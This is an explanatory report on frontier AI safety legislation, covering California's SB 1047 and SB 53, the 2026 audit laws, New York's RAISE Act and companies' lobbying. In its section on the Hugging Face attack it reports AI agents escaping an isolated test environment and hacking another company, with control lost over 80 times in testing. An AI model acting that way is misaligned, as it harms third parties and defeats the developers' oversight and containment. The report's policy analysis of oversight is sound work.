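# Why consistent AI safety law is hard to make, and what AI companies' dealings with governments have produced

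## What AI safety laws regulate, who writes them, and how companies take part

AI safety law is the set of binding rules meant to prevent severe harm from the most capable AI models. It is a small part of the law on AI. Rules on privacy, copyright or discrimination apply to any firm that uses AI, for example to screen job applicants, while AI safety law binds the few companies that train models at or near the limit of current capability. These companies, called frontier developers, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The European Union passed such rules in 2024 as part of its AI Act. California followed in September 2025 with Senate Bill 53, the first US state statute aimed specifically at frontier models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Neither the US Congress nor the British Parliament had passed a comparable law by December 2026.

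California and the EU use different definitions of the AI risks they regulate. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; act without meaningful human oversight to commit a cyberattack or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evade the control of its developer or user. The EU's term, "systemic risk", is broader and includes significant effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society, according to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025).

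### The instruments, from mild to strict

The mildest regulatory tool is the safety framework, a document in which a developer publishes how it assesses severe risks and what it does when a model reaches a danger level. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish one, to cover ten topics in it, including capability thresholds, the security of unreleased models and the risks of internal use, and to justify any material change within 30 days. The statute sets no level of acceptable risk. Companies face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for breaking their own frameworks, so a company can reduce its exposure to penalties by committing to less.

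Incident reporting is more demanding, because the company must tell an authority about a failure soon after discovering it. California's SB 53 allows 15 days, or 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, counts as an incident under SB 53 only if it leads to death or bodily injury. Under that wording, a company might not have to report that its model broke into another company's servers if nobody was hurt.

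In an independent audit, an outside body checks whether a developer follows its framework or the law. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use third parties but does not require them to hire any. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports two difficulties that came up at a panel in Washington that December. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, raised the conflict of interest when companies choose and pay their auditors. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, wanted lawmakers to first define what an audit would measure and against which standard. The second difficulty seems harder to resolve, since an audit against a company's own framework can only show that the company follows that framework.

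Under liability law, a developer pays for harm after it happens, and a court decides how much care the developer owed. Damages don't have the kind of fixed cap that limits a civil penalty. SB 53 gives victims no new right to sue. Only the Attorney General can seek its penalties, and only when a developer fails to produce required documents, makes false statements, fails to report incidents or does not follow its own framework. The statute does not change existing remedies, so an injured person would have to rely on ordinary negligence or product law.

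The strictest form of regulation bars companies from releasing a model until an authority approves it. The EU does not require this approval, but it has some of the powers needed to enforce such a rule. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, can evaluate models before release, restrict access to the market and fine a provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

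### Who falls under the law, and why the number ages

Lawmakers usually identify the most capable models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). California's threshold is 10^26, which President Biden's 2023 executive order also used for a reporting duty until President Trump revoked the order. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations therefore falls under the European rules but not the Californian ones. In California, every developer above the compute threshold must report incidents, but only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, must publish a framework.

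Training compute is a convenient proxy for an AI model's capabilities. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, points to the link between training compute and scores on capability tests. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper that favours strong controls, adds that compute is an objective measure and lets a regulator act early. It regards capability tests as unfit to be the main trigger for regulation because they cannot cover every risk.

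A fixed computing threshold goes out of date because, as companies build bigger computers, unremarkable models pass it. Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates at 10^25 operations or more. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass the EU's threshold within months, and noted that it dates from 2023.

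Meanwhile, better methods let a dangerous model stay below the compute threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists several, including distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. Inference, the running of a model after training, is the most difficult for the law to handle. A model that reasons at length, or tries many answers and keeps the best, gains capability without further training. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) illustrates this with hypothetical figures. A capability that needs 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might need 10^24 in a model that compensates with heavy inference. California narrows the gap by counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards its total, but it does not count inference.

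Raising the compute threshold spares the unremarkable models but lets more of the efficient ones escape, and lowering it does the reverse. Ansari concludes that a threshold works as a first screen but is not enough on its own, which seems right. It is also unclear where the threshold should be set. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares proposals for international agreements on AI. The four that name figures would prohibit training above limits that range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, a thousandfold spread, even though their proponents broadly agree on the aim.

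Legislatures expected these definitions to become outdated. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold by a delegated act, which does not require a new statute. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but it can only recommend changes, which the California Legislature would have to enact through another bill.

### Three senses of "consistent"

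People who call AI law inconsistent may mean that it lacks uniformity, stability or fit. A law has uniformity if a developer owes the same duties in different jurisdictions, stability if those duties stay the same over time, and fit if they match how companies build and use models.

The EU's compute threshold shows that a rule can have one of these properties without the others. It is stable, having stayed the same since 2023, but it is not uniform with California's, which is ten times higher, and it fits poorly because it ignores inference. Raising it to 10^26 would make it uniform with California's but less stable, and it would still ignore inference.

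Some parts of a law can also be more stable than others. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* describes a regulation of July 2026 that postponed the Act's duties for "high-risk" uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, while the duties for general-purpose models, which include frontier models, did not change. How well a law fits the technology also depends on more than compute. Developers now use their strongest models in-house, and duties that begin at public release do not cover unreleased models. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the EU Act may cover models that a company never releases. California explicitly requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

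### Four proposed obstacles

Why do legislatures find these properties hard to achieve? Four explanations recur, and each is a claim that cases can bear out or contradict.

One argument is that legislators know less than the companies. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to the dominant technology firms, which have expertise and a stake in the outcome. But companies are not the only source of expertise. The California Legislature's analysis of SB 53 names three advocacy groups as the source of the bill: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. The claim holds in a given case only if lawmakers lacked knowledge that only the companies had, and the text was worse as a result.

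Another explanation is that rules change when political coalitions do. The federal reporting duty at 10^26 operations lasted only until the presidency changed hands. In December 2026, an Associated Press report carried by WPXI described Democrats preparing to take over a Congress whose Republican leaders had mostly favoured innovation over safeguards. If changing coalitions are the main obstacle to consistent law, duties should shift after elections even without any technical change.

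Third, several authorities can regulate the same developer. A company in San Francisco is subject to California and EU law, and perhaps soon to federal law. An industry association counted 1,134 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025. Congress could settle the matter through preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. The federal standard could be a floor, which leaves stricter state laws in force, or a ceiling, which state laws may not exceed. California's SB 53 overrides city and county rules on the subject, gives way where federal law preempts it, and lets the state accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict.

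The last difficulty is that the technology changes faster than bills pass. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said in Keith's report about a proposed federal bill that would preempt state laws for that long. The Commission's enforcement powers also start about three years after the EU chose a compute figure. But slow legislation cannot be the whole explanation, because the Commission could have changed the figure without a new law. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review among the Commission's priorities for the year, but Bertuzzi noted that in April the Commission had still not committed to an update. If speed were the main problem, laws without fixed numbers should stay up to date longer than laws with them.

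### How companies take part

Companies take part by testifying at hearings, answering written consultations, helping to draft texts, endorsing or opposing bills, and suing. They or their executives also spend on elections. In the United States, they often do this through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give to candidates or coordinate spending with them. Companies also make voluntary commitments to governments, which are public promises that are not legally enforceable.

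Voluntary practices can become the basis for law. The California Legislature found that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks as a best practice, and it made such frameworks compulsory because not every developer reported consistently. One can read this as a legislature sensibly building on what works, or as an industry choosing its own rules in advance.

Lawmakers have good reasons to listen to AI developers, who know what their models can do, how a training run proceeds and which duties are technically impossible to meet. Developers' participation becomes a problem when it produces regulatory capture, in which rules serve the regulated industry rather than the public. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues count a policy as capture only if it goes against the public interest and industry influence caused it. A bad law that no company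 wanted is therefore not capture, and neither is a good law that companies helped to write. In the economist George Stigler's classic 1971 theory, established firms seek strict rules that keep rivals out. Wei and colleagues also count cases in which firms weaken or prevent rules.

Their evidence comes from 17 interviews in January and February 2024. The interviewees were a current and a former congressional staffer and people from research and civil society, mostly in the United States. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. When asked how industry influences policy, interviewees most often named agenda-setting, meaning control over which problems and solutions policymakers discuss (15 of 17 interviews). Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews, influence through academia in 10, and information management, such as withholding facts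 about a model, in 9. Most interviewees worried that regulatory capture would lead to weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. Most did not think industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI.

The counts show what a small group of informed outsiders found important, not how much any channel achieved. They describe a time before California or the EU had a frontier law in force. The interviewees also proposed 14 goals for AI regulation, which makes it hard to say when a policy has gone against the public interest.

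Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, are much more pessimistic and call for policymakers to treat capture as an emergency. They sorted capture into 27 mechanisms and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. But they say the study does not quantify the extent of capture, and news coverage probably over-represents conflict, so the more cautious view of Wei and colleagues fits the evidence better.

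Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, examined 2,664 comments on 40 US federal consultations about AI and found that businesses cited less than other organisations. At equal length, comments from universities, civil society, government bodies and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses. This is evidence against the common suspicion that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material, though companies can convey knowledge without citing sources and may save their best arguments for private meetings.

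### Tracing influence

Five questions, the same for every company and every law, allow a comparison:

1. What did each company ask for?
2. Through which channel did it ask?
3. What changed in the text?
4. What does the measure now require?
5. Did it last?

This report credits or blames a company for a change only if documents show that the company asked for the change before it was made. The same standard applies to companies that call for regulation and companies that fight it.

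Even a complete record may not show who influenced a rule, because several parties may want the same thing. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany were pressing for a higher compute threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also supported revising the threshold. If the Commission raised it, the new number alone would not show whose argument had persuaded it. Official acknowledgement of an argument is also weak evidence of its influence. Tran and colleagues cite an analysis of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text.

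Letters, testimony and successive drafts can show that a company changed a bill, but they don't capture the private conversation after which a legislator never introduces one. Wei and colleagues note that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private, so counting only documented changes will tend to understate what companies achieved, most of all where they wanted no legislation.

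## California: from the vetoed SB 1047 to SB 53 and the 2026 audit laws

In February 2024, Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047. It would have made AI developers test their largest models, keep the ability to shut them down and be liable for some of the harm they caused. The California Legislature passed the bill that August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. In 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, a milder bill, also by Wiener, that relies mainly on disclosure. On 9 September 2026 he signed two laws on AI auditors, and nine days later he ordered state agencies to study several of the measures he had vetoed.

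### What SB 1047 would have required

SB 1047 covered models whose training both used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million, according to a July summary by the law firm Orrick (2024). As computing gets cheaper, a training run of 10^26 operations will eventually cost less than $100 million. The cost test would then have kept the law from covering more and more ordinary models, as the EU's law does because it uses a single figure. The bill fixed this definition only until January 2027, after which a state agency could have revised the compute figure (ETO AGORA, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*).

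Before training a model, developers covered by SB 1047 would have had to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety and security protocol, according to the law-firm blog Inside Global Tech. The protocol was the forerunner of the safety framework that SB 53 now requires. Developers would also have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and, in the final version of the bill, hire outside auditors.

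Many people who work with open models, which anyone can download and modify, feared the shutdown requirement. Staff of a California State Assembly committee replied that it applied only to models a developer controlled. A company would not have had to build a remote off switch into copies on other people's computers. This answered the objection but left a gap, since a dangerous open model would have stayed in use after its developer shut down its own copies.

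### Anthropic's requests and the August amendments

On 23 July 2024, Anthropic sent a "support if amended" letter to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly's Appropriations Committee (Anthropic, 2024). The letter declined to back SB 1047 as it stood and named the changes that would win Anthropic's support. At that point the bill would have required testing good enough to give "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause a catastrophe, meaning mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. A new state body, the Frontier Model Division, would have issued guidance that developers had to consider. The state could have sued for large penalties even if no harm had occurred.

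Anthropic's main objection was that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Its own safety framework was less than a year old, and applying it to a product launch for the first time had revealed many ambiguities. A state agency that had never built a frontier model might therefore require the wrong things. Anthropic proposed that companies write and publish their own protocols and that, until harm occurred, the state mainly enforce honesty about them. If a substandard protocol then materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model. Anthropic argued that a developer, unlike a laptop manufacturer, can train its product to refuse to help a terrorist.

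The weakness of this proposal is that liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay, and a catastrophe could cost far more. Anthropic's proposal partly addressed this by letting the state intervene early against imminent, catastrophic risks. But the state would struggle to spot such a risk if it could not check whether a company's precautions were adequate.

The committee amended the bill in mid-August. Four sources show how far the changes followed Anthropic's requests: the company's second letter, sent to Newsom on 21 August (Anthropic, 2024), and accounts of the new text in Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024), Pluribus News and thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047*.

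| What Anthropic asked for in July | Granted? | The bill after the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Mostly | The division disappeared, but some of its powers moved to the Government Operations Agency, which could also set binding requirements for auditors (Anthropic) |
| Limit enforcement before harm to missing or ignored protocols, false statements and imminent catastrophic risk | Partly | Civil penalties required harm or a threat to public safety (Pluribus News), but the Attorney General could still seek court orders to enforce the whole bill (Anthropic) |
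| Let courts weigh the quality of a protocol when they judge whether a developer took reasonable care | Yes | The bill tied liability to the quality of the protocol (Anthropic) |
| Remove criminal penalties for perjury | Yes | Civil penalties replaced them (Campus Technology) |
| Count a fine-tuned model as new only above $10 million or 10% of the original cost, whichever is greater | Largely | Duties began at $10 million of fine-tuning (thezvi) |
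| Drop the duty of cloud providers to identify large customers | No | The duty stayed (Anthropic) |
| Extend the deadline for incident reports from 72 hours to 15 days | No | The deadline stayed short (Anthropic) |
| Narrow whistleblower protection and leave out contractors | No | Anthropic still called the protection too expansive (Anthropic) |

Anthropic deserves some credit or blame for these changes. It made its requests about three weeks before the committee acted, and Wiener said that the amendments took its concerns into account (Los Angeles Times, 2024). *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote* (Zeff, 2024) quotes him as saying he had addressed the core concerns of Anthropic "and many others in the industry". This second statement suggests that other companies had raised some of the same points, so Anthropic may not have been decisive on each of them. The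 $10 million figure for fine-tuning is stronger evidence of Anthropic's influence, because it appears in the company's letter.

Anthropic had promised to support the bill only if the Legislature made all the changes the company requested. In August it described the new text as about halfway between its proposed version and the original. It told Newsom that the benefits likely outweighed the costs, though it said it was not certain of this, and that the burdens were probably manageable, but it did not ask him to sign the bill.

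### The opposition and the votes

OpenAI opposed the bill and, like other critics, wanted Congress rather than the states to regulate AI safety, LAist reported. Wiener replied that he agreed in principle and probably would not have introduced SB 1047 if Congress had acted. But he said Congress was paralysed and, apart from banning TikTok, had passed no major technology regulation since the 1990s. In its August letter, Anthropic similarly said that the federal government might be best placed to handle national security risks but doubted that Congress would act in time. More than two years later, Congress had still not passed a frontier AI law, so the case for waiting looks weaker now than it did in 2024.

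Google and Meta also wrote to Wiener objecting to the bill. Elon Musk, whose company xAI trains frontier models, supported it. He called it a "tough call" and compared AI with other products that can endanger the public, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024). The companies' positions therefore did not depend only on their size or the costs they would have faced.

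Eight members of Congress from California took the unusual step of intervening in a state bill, as Pho (2026) recalled in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Members wrote to Newsom on 15 August with serious concerns. Four days later, in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), they told Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas that amendments had improved the bill but that its basic construction still had substantial problems. The same amendments brought Anthropic close to supporting the bill.

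Support in the Senate fell over the summer, even though the bill had become milder. The Senate passed an early version by 32 votes to 1 in May, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1047*. Wiener's staff reported that the Assembly passed the amended bill by 49 to 15 in August (*Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*) and that the Senate gave final approval by 29 to 9 (*Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*). Anthropic's explanation was that the bill's proponents had paid too little attention to unnecessary burdens until very late.

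### Newsom's veto and the objection to size

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before protecting the public, but he feared that the bill would curtail innovation, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In his veto message, he also objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be as dangerous, and that it did not consider whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. The law firm Pillsbury had made the related point that the bill would apply to every large model whatever its potential for harm.

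This criticism combines two possible errors, since a size threshold can catch harmless large models and miss dangerous small ones. The bill's supporters had a good answer to the first error. Only a handful of companies would have had duties under it, and many of them already did similar testing, according to the campaign page *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*. A developer that spends $100 million on training a model can also afford to test it, and can't know that a large model is harmless without testing it.

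They had no equally good answer to the second, since distillation and heavy inference can make smaller models dangerous. That is a reason for a law to cover some smaller models, but the veto left the large ones unregulated as well. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and adds annual revenue, another measure of size. So his objection to regulating by size cannot explain why he rejected one bill and accepted the other. The bills differed far more in the duties they put on developers than in the models they covered.

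Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) attributes the veto to the technology industry's objections. OpenAI did ask for a veto before Newsom decided, but so did members of his own party in Congress, who shared his fear that the bill would harm innovation. The record does not show how much OpenAI's opposition mattered.

### The working group and SB 53

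After the veto, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, according to Senator Scott Wiener's office. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Jennifer Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who then headed the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute. Their final report, published in June 2025, recommended public disclosure, whistleblower protections, third-party assessments and a system for reporting incidents.

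The report's approach became known as "trust but verify". A legislature that acts early may write the wrong rules into law, while one that waits for proof may act too late. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie report on how to implement SB 53, describes a proposed solution in which companies design their own precautions, because they hold much of the expertise, and publish the evidence behind them. Public bodies then check the companies' claims and use what they learn to write better laws.

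Disclosure, incident reporting and whistleblower protection all made it into SB 53, but third-party assessment largely did not. Around mid-2025 the bill still required audits of whether developers followed their own protocols. According to another paper by staff of the California State Assembly, these audits would have started in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The final law dropped the audits, so the state gets many company documents but has few independent ways to check them.

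Wiener had already dropped liability when he announced a new version of the bill in 2025. He ended one social media message about it with "No liability", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the law. That may well be true of the industry as a whole, but holding a particular company responsible for the loss of the audits would require a letter or testimony in which it asked for their removal.

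After his work for the state, Cuéllar joined Anthropic as its chief global affairs officer. The move shows how small the pool of experts is, but is not evidence that he favoured the company. Among the contributors to *Trust but Verify*, one writer moved to the California agency that receives incident reports, and an adviser moved to OpenAI.

### What SB 53 requires

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois later passed similar laws. Alongside safety frameworks and incident reports, SB 53 imposes several further duties, which National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) sets out:

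- Large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must review their frameworks at least once a year.
- Developers must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. Large developers must include a summary of its capabilities, its limitations and the results of their safety assessments.
- Large developers must send their summaries of risks from internal use to the California Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they give the office in writing.
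- Developers may not retaliate against covered employees who disclose information about catastrophic risks. They must tell these employees about their rights and provide an internal channel for concerns.

The Attorney General enforces the rest of the law, but whistleblowers can sue over retaliation themselves. That right matters because much of the law depends on companies' statements about their own conduct, and employees are often the only people outside management who can tell whether those statements are true.

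Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 does not require developers to build a shutdown capability or undergo audits, does not require cloud providers to identify their customers, and creates no new liability for harm. It gives developers 15 days to report most critical incidents, while SB 1047 would have allowed 72 hours.

These differences closely follow Anthropic's July 2024 letter, which asked for published protocols whose content the state would not prescribe, enforcement focused on honesty and compliance, no new regulator, no customer checks and a 15-day deadline. SB 53 meets all of these requests. It omits a developer's shared liability after a catastrophe, which Anthropic had called the core of its proposal. A veto and an expert report came between the letter and SB 53, so the letter may have been only one of several causes.

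In its second 2024 letter, Anthropic had also warned against relying on transparency alone, because companies could declare very weak precautions and face nothing worse than public disapproval. SB 53 only partly avoids this problem, since it does not penalize companies for weak frameworks. Anthropic endorsed the bill anyway in September 2025. It praised the bill for using disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047, and repeated that it would prefer a federal law but could not wait for one.

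### OpenAI's letter and its subpoenas

In an August 2025 letter to Newsom, OpenAI proposed that California treat developers as compliant with state rules if they had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models or had a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI, the Commerce Department body that tests AI models. OpenAI argued that this would spare companies from duplicate and conflicting duties.

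SB 53 contains only a narrow version of this idea, in the clause that lets the state accept a federal rule on incident reporting. Neither signing the European code nor making a voluntary agreement with a federal agency counts as compliance. OpenAI therefore got little of what it asked for, and the resemblance alone does not prove that the clause came from its letter. Its proposal would have made the rules more uniform, but it would also have let a company satisfy a binding state law through an agreement that the company had negotiated itself and could perhaps leave.

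In October 2025, Nathan Calvin publicly accused OpenAI of using its court battle with Elon Musk as a pretext to intimidate critics while SB 53 was pending. Calvin is general counsel of Encode, one of the three advocacy groups behind the bill. He wrote that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home in August with a subpoena from OpenAI. The company demanded his private messages with California legislators, among other things.

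Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had intervened in that litigation on Musk's side and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding Encode. Encode had filed a brief in the case, which gave OpenAI a reason to ask about its links with Musk, but this does not clearly explain why OpenAI needed an advocate's correspondence with legislators. The subpoenas did not stop SB 53, but they may have made advocacy more expensive for small groups, which have to pay lawyers to answer them.

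### The Hugging Face attack and the enforcement record

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Pho, the state said the attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. The law also covers models that deceive their developers to get around safety controls, but that provision evidently did not apply to the attack.

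SB 1047 would probably have covered the attack. Its list of safety incidents included critical failures of technical or administrative controls that increased the risk of a critical harm, even if no one was injured. Wiener told Pho that California should have kept the original bill. He has a good case on reporting, but it is less clear that SB 1047 would have prevented the attack, because OpenAI already had a published safety framework and believed it was testing the agents in isolation.

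In August 2026, after its own models had caused the damage, OpenAI called for a stricter law, although it had opposed SB 1047 two years earlier. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reported that the company wanted SB 53 amended to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. It defined serious incidents as conduct that could bypass another party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

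California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The complaint says that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). Bonta alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards and that its conduct is a public nuisance. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them (Associated Press, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*). OpenAI denies stonewalling the investigation and says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

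The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Neither that report nor the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) mentions SB 53, so the state's most prominent action against a frontier developer appears to rest on general laws that predate the technology. *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026) reports that Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation, a small fraction of SB 53's $1 million maximum. General laws need no definition of a frontier model or a safety incident, but a company learns what it should have done only afterwards, from a court.

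### The audit laws of September 2026

On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed two laws on verification, which SB 53 had mostly left out. They regulate auditors but do not require any developer to hire one.

AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a register of AI auditors, and from 2029 only those on it may check whether an AI system's internal controls meet state law. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes the conditions. Auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work or have interests that would impair their objectivity. They may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, was materially responsible for the subject of the audit at the audited company. Their reports must state the limits of the audit and whether the company followed its own safety standards. Auditors must keep the records for at least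 ten years.

SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, adds a voluntary higher tier, in which the state can designate auditors with proven expertise in AI risks as "independent verification organizations". Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes this model of oversight, sponsored the bill. An early version would have given developers certified by such bodies a defence against claims for injury or damage, which raised fears that companies could buy protection from lawsuits. Under the final law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case over harm from a model. Companies still benefit from having an audit, but a court can disregard a poor one.

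OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the audit laws. They gave up little by doing so, since neither law forces them to do anything, though both companies have also committed to outside evaluation of their work. One remaining problem is that developers choose and pay their auditors. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Rules against financial conflicts do not remove this pressure, because an auditor with no other ties to a developer still wants the next contract and continued access to its models.

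### The return of the vetoed measures

On 18 September, Newsom issued an order that brought forward some of the deadlines in both laws and asked for proposals to strengthen SB 53, which had been in force for less than nine months. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026) reports that the order raised the possibility of placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, verifying safety frameworks, requiring a "kill switch" and making companies report losses of control such as the Hugging Face attack. The incidents of that summer explain the reversal better than a change of political coalition does, since the same governor was still in office.

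The resulting report, dated 16 November, goes further than SB 1047 in some respects. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reported that state standards would apply throughout a model's development and that licensed auditors would give regulators their unredacted findings. Officials could order a developer to halt a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect at once, though the developer could ask a court to suspend it. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, but it would not have given officials this kind of emergency power.

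The report's proposals would also reverse several provisions of SB 53 that match Anthropic's 2024 requests. Developers would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees, according to CalMatters. The experts suggested that state officials might assign evaluations to auditors, to make auditors less dependent on their clients. They also proposed powers to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. Neither of Wiener's bills had addressed this directly.

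Anthropic responded cautiously. In the version of the CalMatters story on HeadTopics, Cuéllar said the company was encouraged to see the report advance the discussion on issues such as independent evaluation, but he did not endorse the shutdown power.

By late November, Newsom's administration had drafted a bill that he wanted legislators to pass within 30 days, before he left office, according to Saxena in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*. His elected successor, Xavier Becerra, also promised to work quickly with the Legislature on full incident reporting and a real shutdown authority.

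## New York and Illinois: copying California's law and changing it

The New York Legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53 in California. The RAISE Act was stricter than SB 53, but Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated a replacement that follows SB 53 closely. In 2026 Illinois based its own law, SB 315, largely on the California and New York laws. Illinois also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, which neither of the other states does.

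### The RAISE Act of June 2025

The text that passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), had more in common with the vetoed SB 1047 than with SB 53. Like SB 1047, it covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. Its central rule barred developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The act defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, caused by a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or by a model doing something that would be a serious crime if a human did it.

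Under the New York bill, a developer would have had to judge first whether a model's risk was unreasonable, but the Attorney General could have asked a court to overrule that judgement and block the release. MultiState's *New York's AI safety bill faces uncertain fate* described a ban on models that the developer itself determines to be too risky, but the bill's text does not limit the ban to those models.

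The June text also closed two gaps in SB 53. It covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in computing, regardless of how many operations it took. It also required developers to report dangerous failures even if nobody was hurt. Safety incidents included a model acting on its own without a user's request, the theft or escape of model weights, and a critical failure of controls, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Developers would have had 72 hours to report an incident to the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division.

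The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act*, as introduced in March 2025, had a section on the rights of employees. The Legislature passed the bill without that section, and later amendments did not restore it. New York's law therefore has no counterpart to the whistleblower rules of California and Illinois.

### Hochul's replacement

Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025, after legislators had agreed to change it the following year. She objected in her signing memorandum that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Legislators introduced the agreed amendment on 6 January 2026 and finished passing it on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to Mondaq's *New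 York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*.

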